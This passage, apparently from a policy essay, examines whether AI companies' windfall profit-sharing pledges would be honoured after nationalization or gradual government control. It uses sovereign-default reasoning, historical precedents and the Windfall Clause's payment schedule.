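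In the earlier example of a government that pays to regain credit, the patient government valued access to credit at nine times its yearly benefit. If it valued the benefits of keeping a promise the same way, honouring the $50 billion pledge would make sense only if those benefits exceeded about $5.6 billion a year. A country that borrows heavily could easily gain that much from cheaper credit, but a state with no need to borrow would have to gain it some other way.

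Dropping the pledge might not frighten investors. In the example above, the shareholders receive the full $950 billion, so other companies' shareholders would learn only that the state compensates owners but not charities. The timing is also bad for the beneficiaries. Governments tend to default on loans in bad times and seize companies in good ones, and a windfall pledge falls due only in very good times. The government couldn't claim it was unable to afford the payment, but it would have the most to gain from keeping the money.

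Beneficiaries who can vote have some power to protect a pledge. If every American received $1,000 a year from AI shares, a party that proposed to end the payments would probably lose votes. In Alaska, Michael Dunleavy won the 2018 election for governor after promising full oil dividends, although the legislature then refused to pay them. Even Northern Rock's charity got its £45 million because people in the region complained. But votes would not protect a pledge after a coup, and foreign beneficiaries cannot vote.

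Some foreign beneficiaries could put pressure on the state in other ways. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, so a government that depended on those machines would have reason to keep a promise to the Dutch. Very poor countries need a pledge to all of humanity most but have much less to bargain with, so a government may be more likely to break its promise to them.

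Assets abroad could also help a pledge's beneficiaries, as Iran's frozen deposits helped American claimants. An AI company with data centres in other countries could not easily move them home, and foreign courts give a state's commercial property less protection than its embassies. Beneficiaries would still need a legal claim that those courts recognized, or a government willing to act for them. Even then, the state could keep the models, its most valuable asset, by copying them before any dispute began.

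### What writers on AI have considered

O'Keefe and colleagues give the most detailed analysis of whether a windfall pledge is enforceable. One of their precedents suggests that a company may offer to share its profits partly to avoid nationalization. Union Minière, a Belgian company, made huge profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and a possible takeover, it offered the colonial government money for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the company's profits. Independent Congo seized the company's mines two decades later, and we can't know whether the gift would have prevented this.

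Nobody appears to have worked out who would owe the promised money if a state took over a company that had signed a pledge, or what would happen to a pledge after a revolution. Writers on nationalization have mostly asked who would control the models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) argues that an outright American takeover would raise compensation and constitutional questions that would be hard to settle quickly. It predicts that the government will instead increase its control in stages, through reporting rules, approval of releases and priority access, while the companies stay privately owned. It argues that China will also prefer to steer its companies, because seizing them could drive away the engineers they depend on.

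Gradual government control could shrink the payments due under a pledge without breaking it, so the beneficiaries would have no breach to sue over. On the Windfall Clause's illustrative schedule, with world output at $120 trillion, a company with a profit of $1.5 trillion would owe $70.8 billion. If the government made the company supply public agencies at low prices and its profit fell to $1.1 trillion, it would owe only $9.8 billion. A fall of about 27 per cent in profit would cut the payment by 86 per cent.
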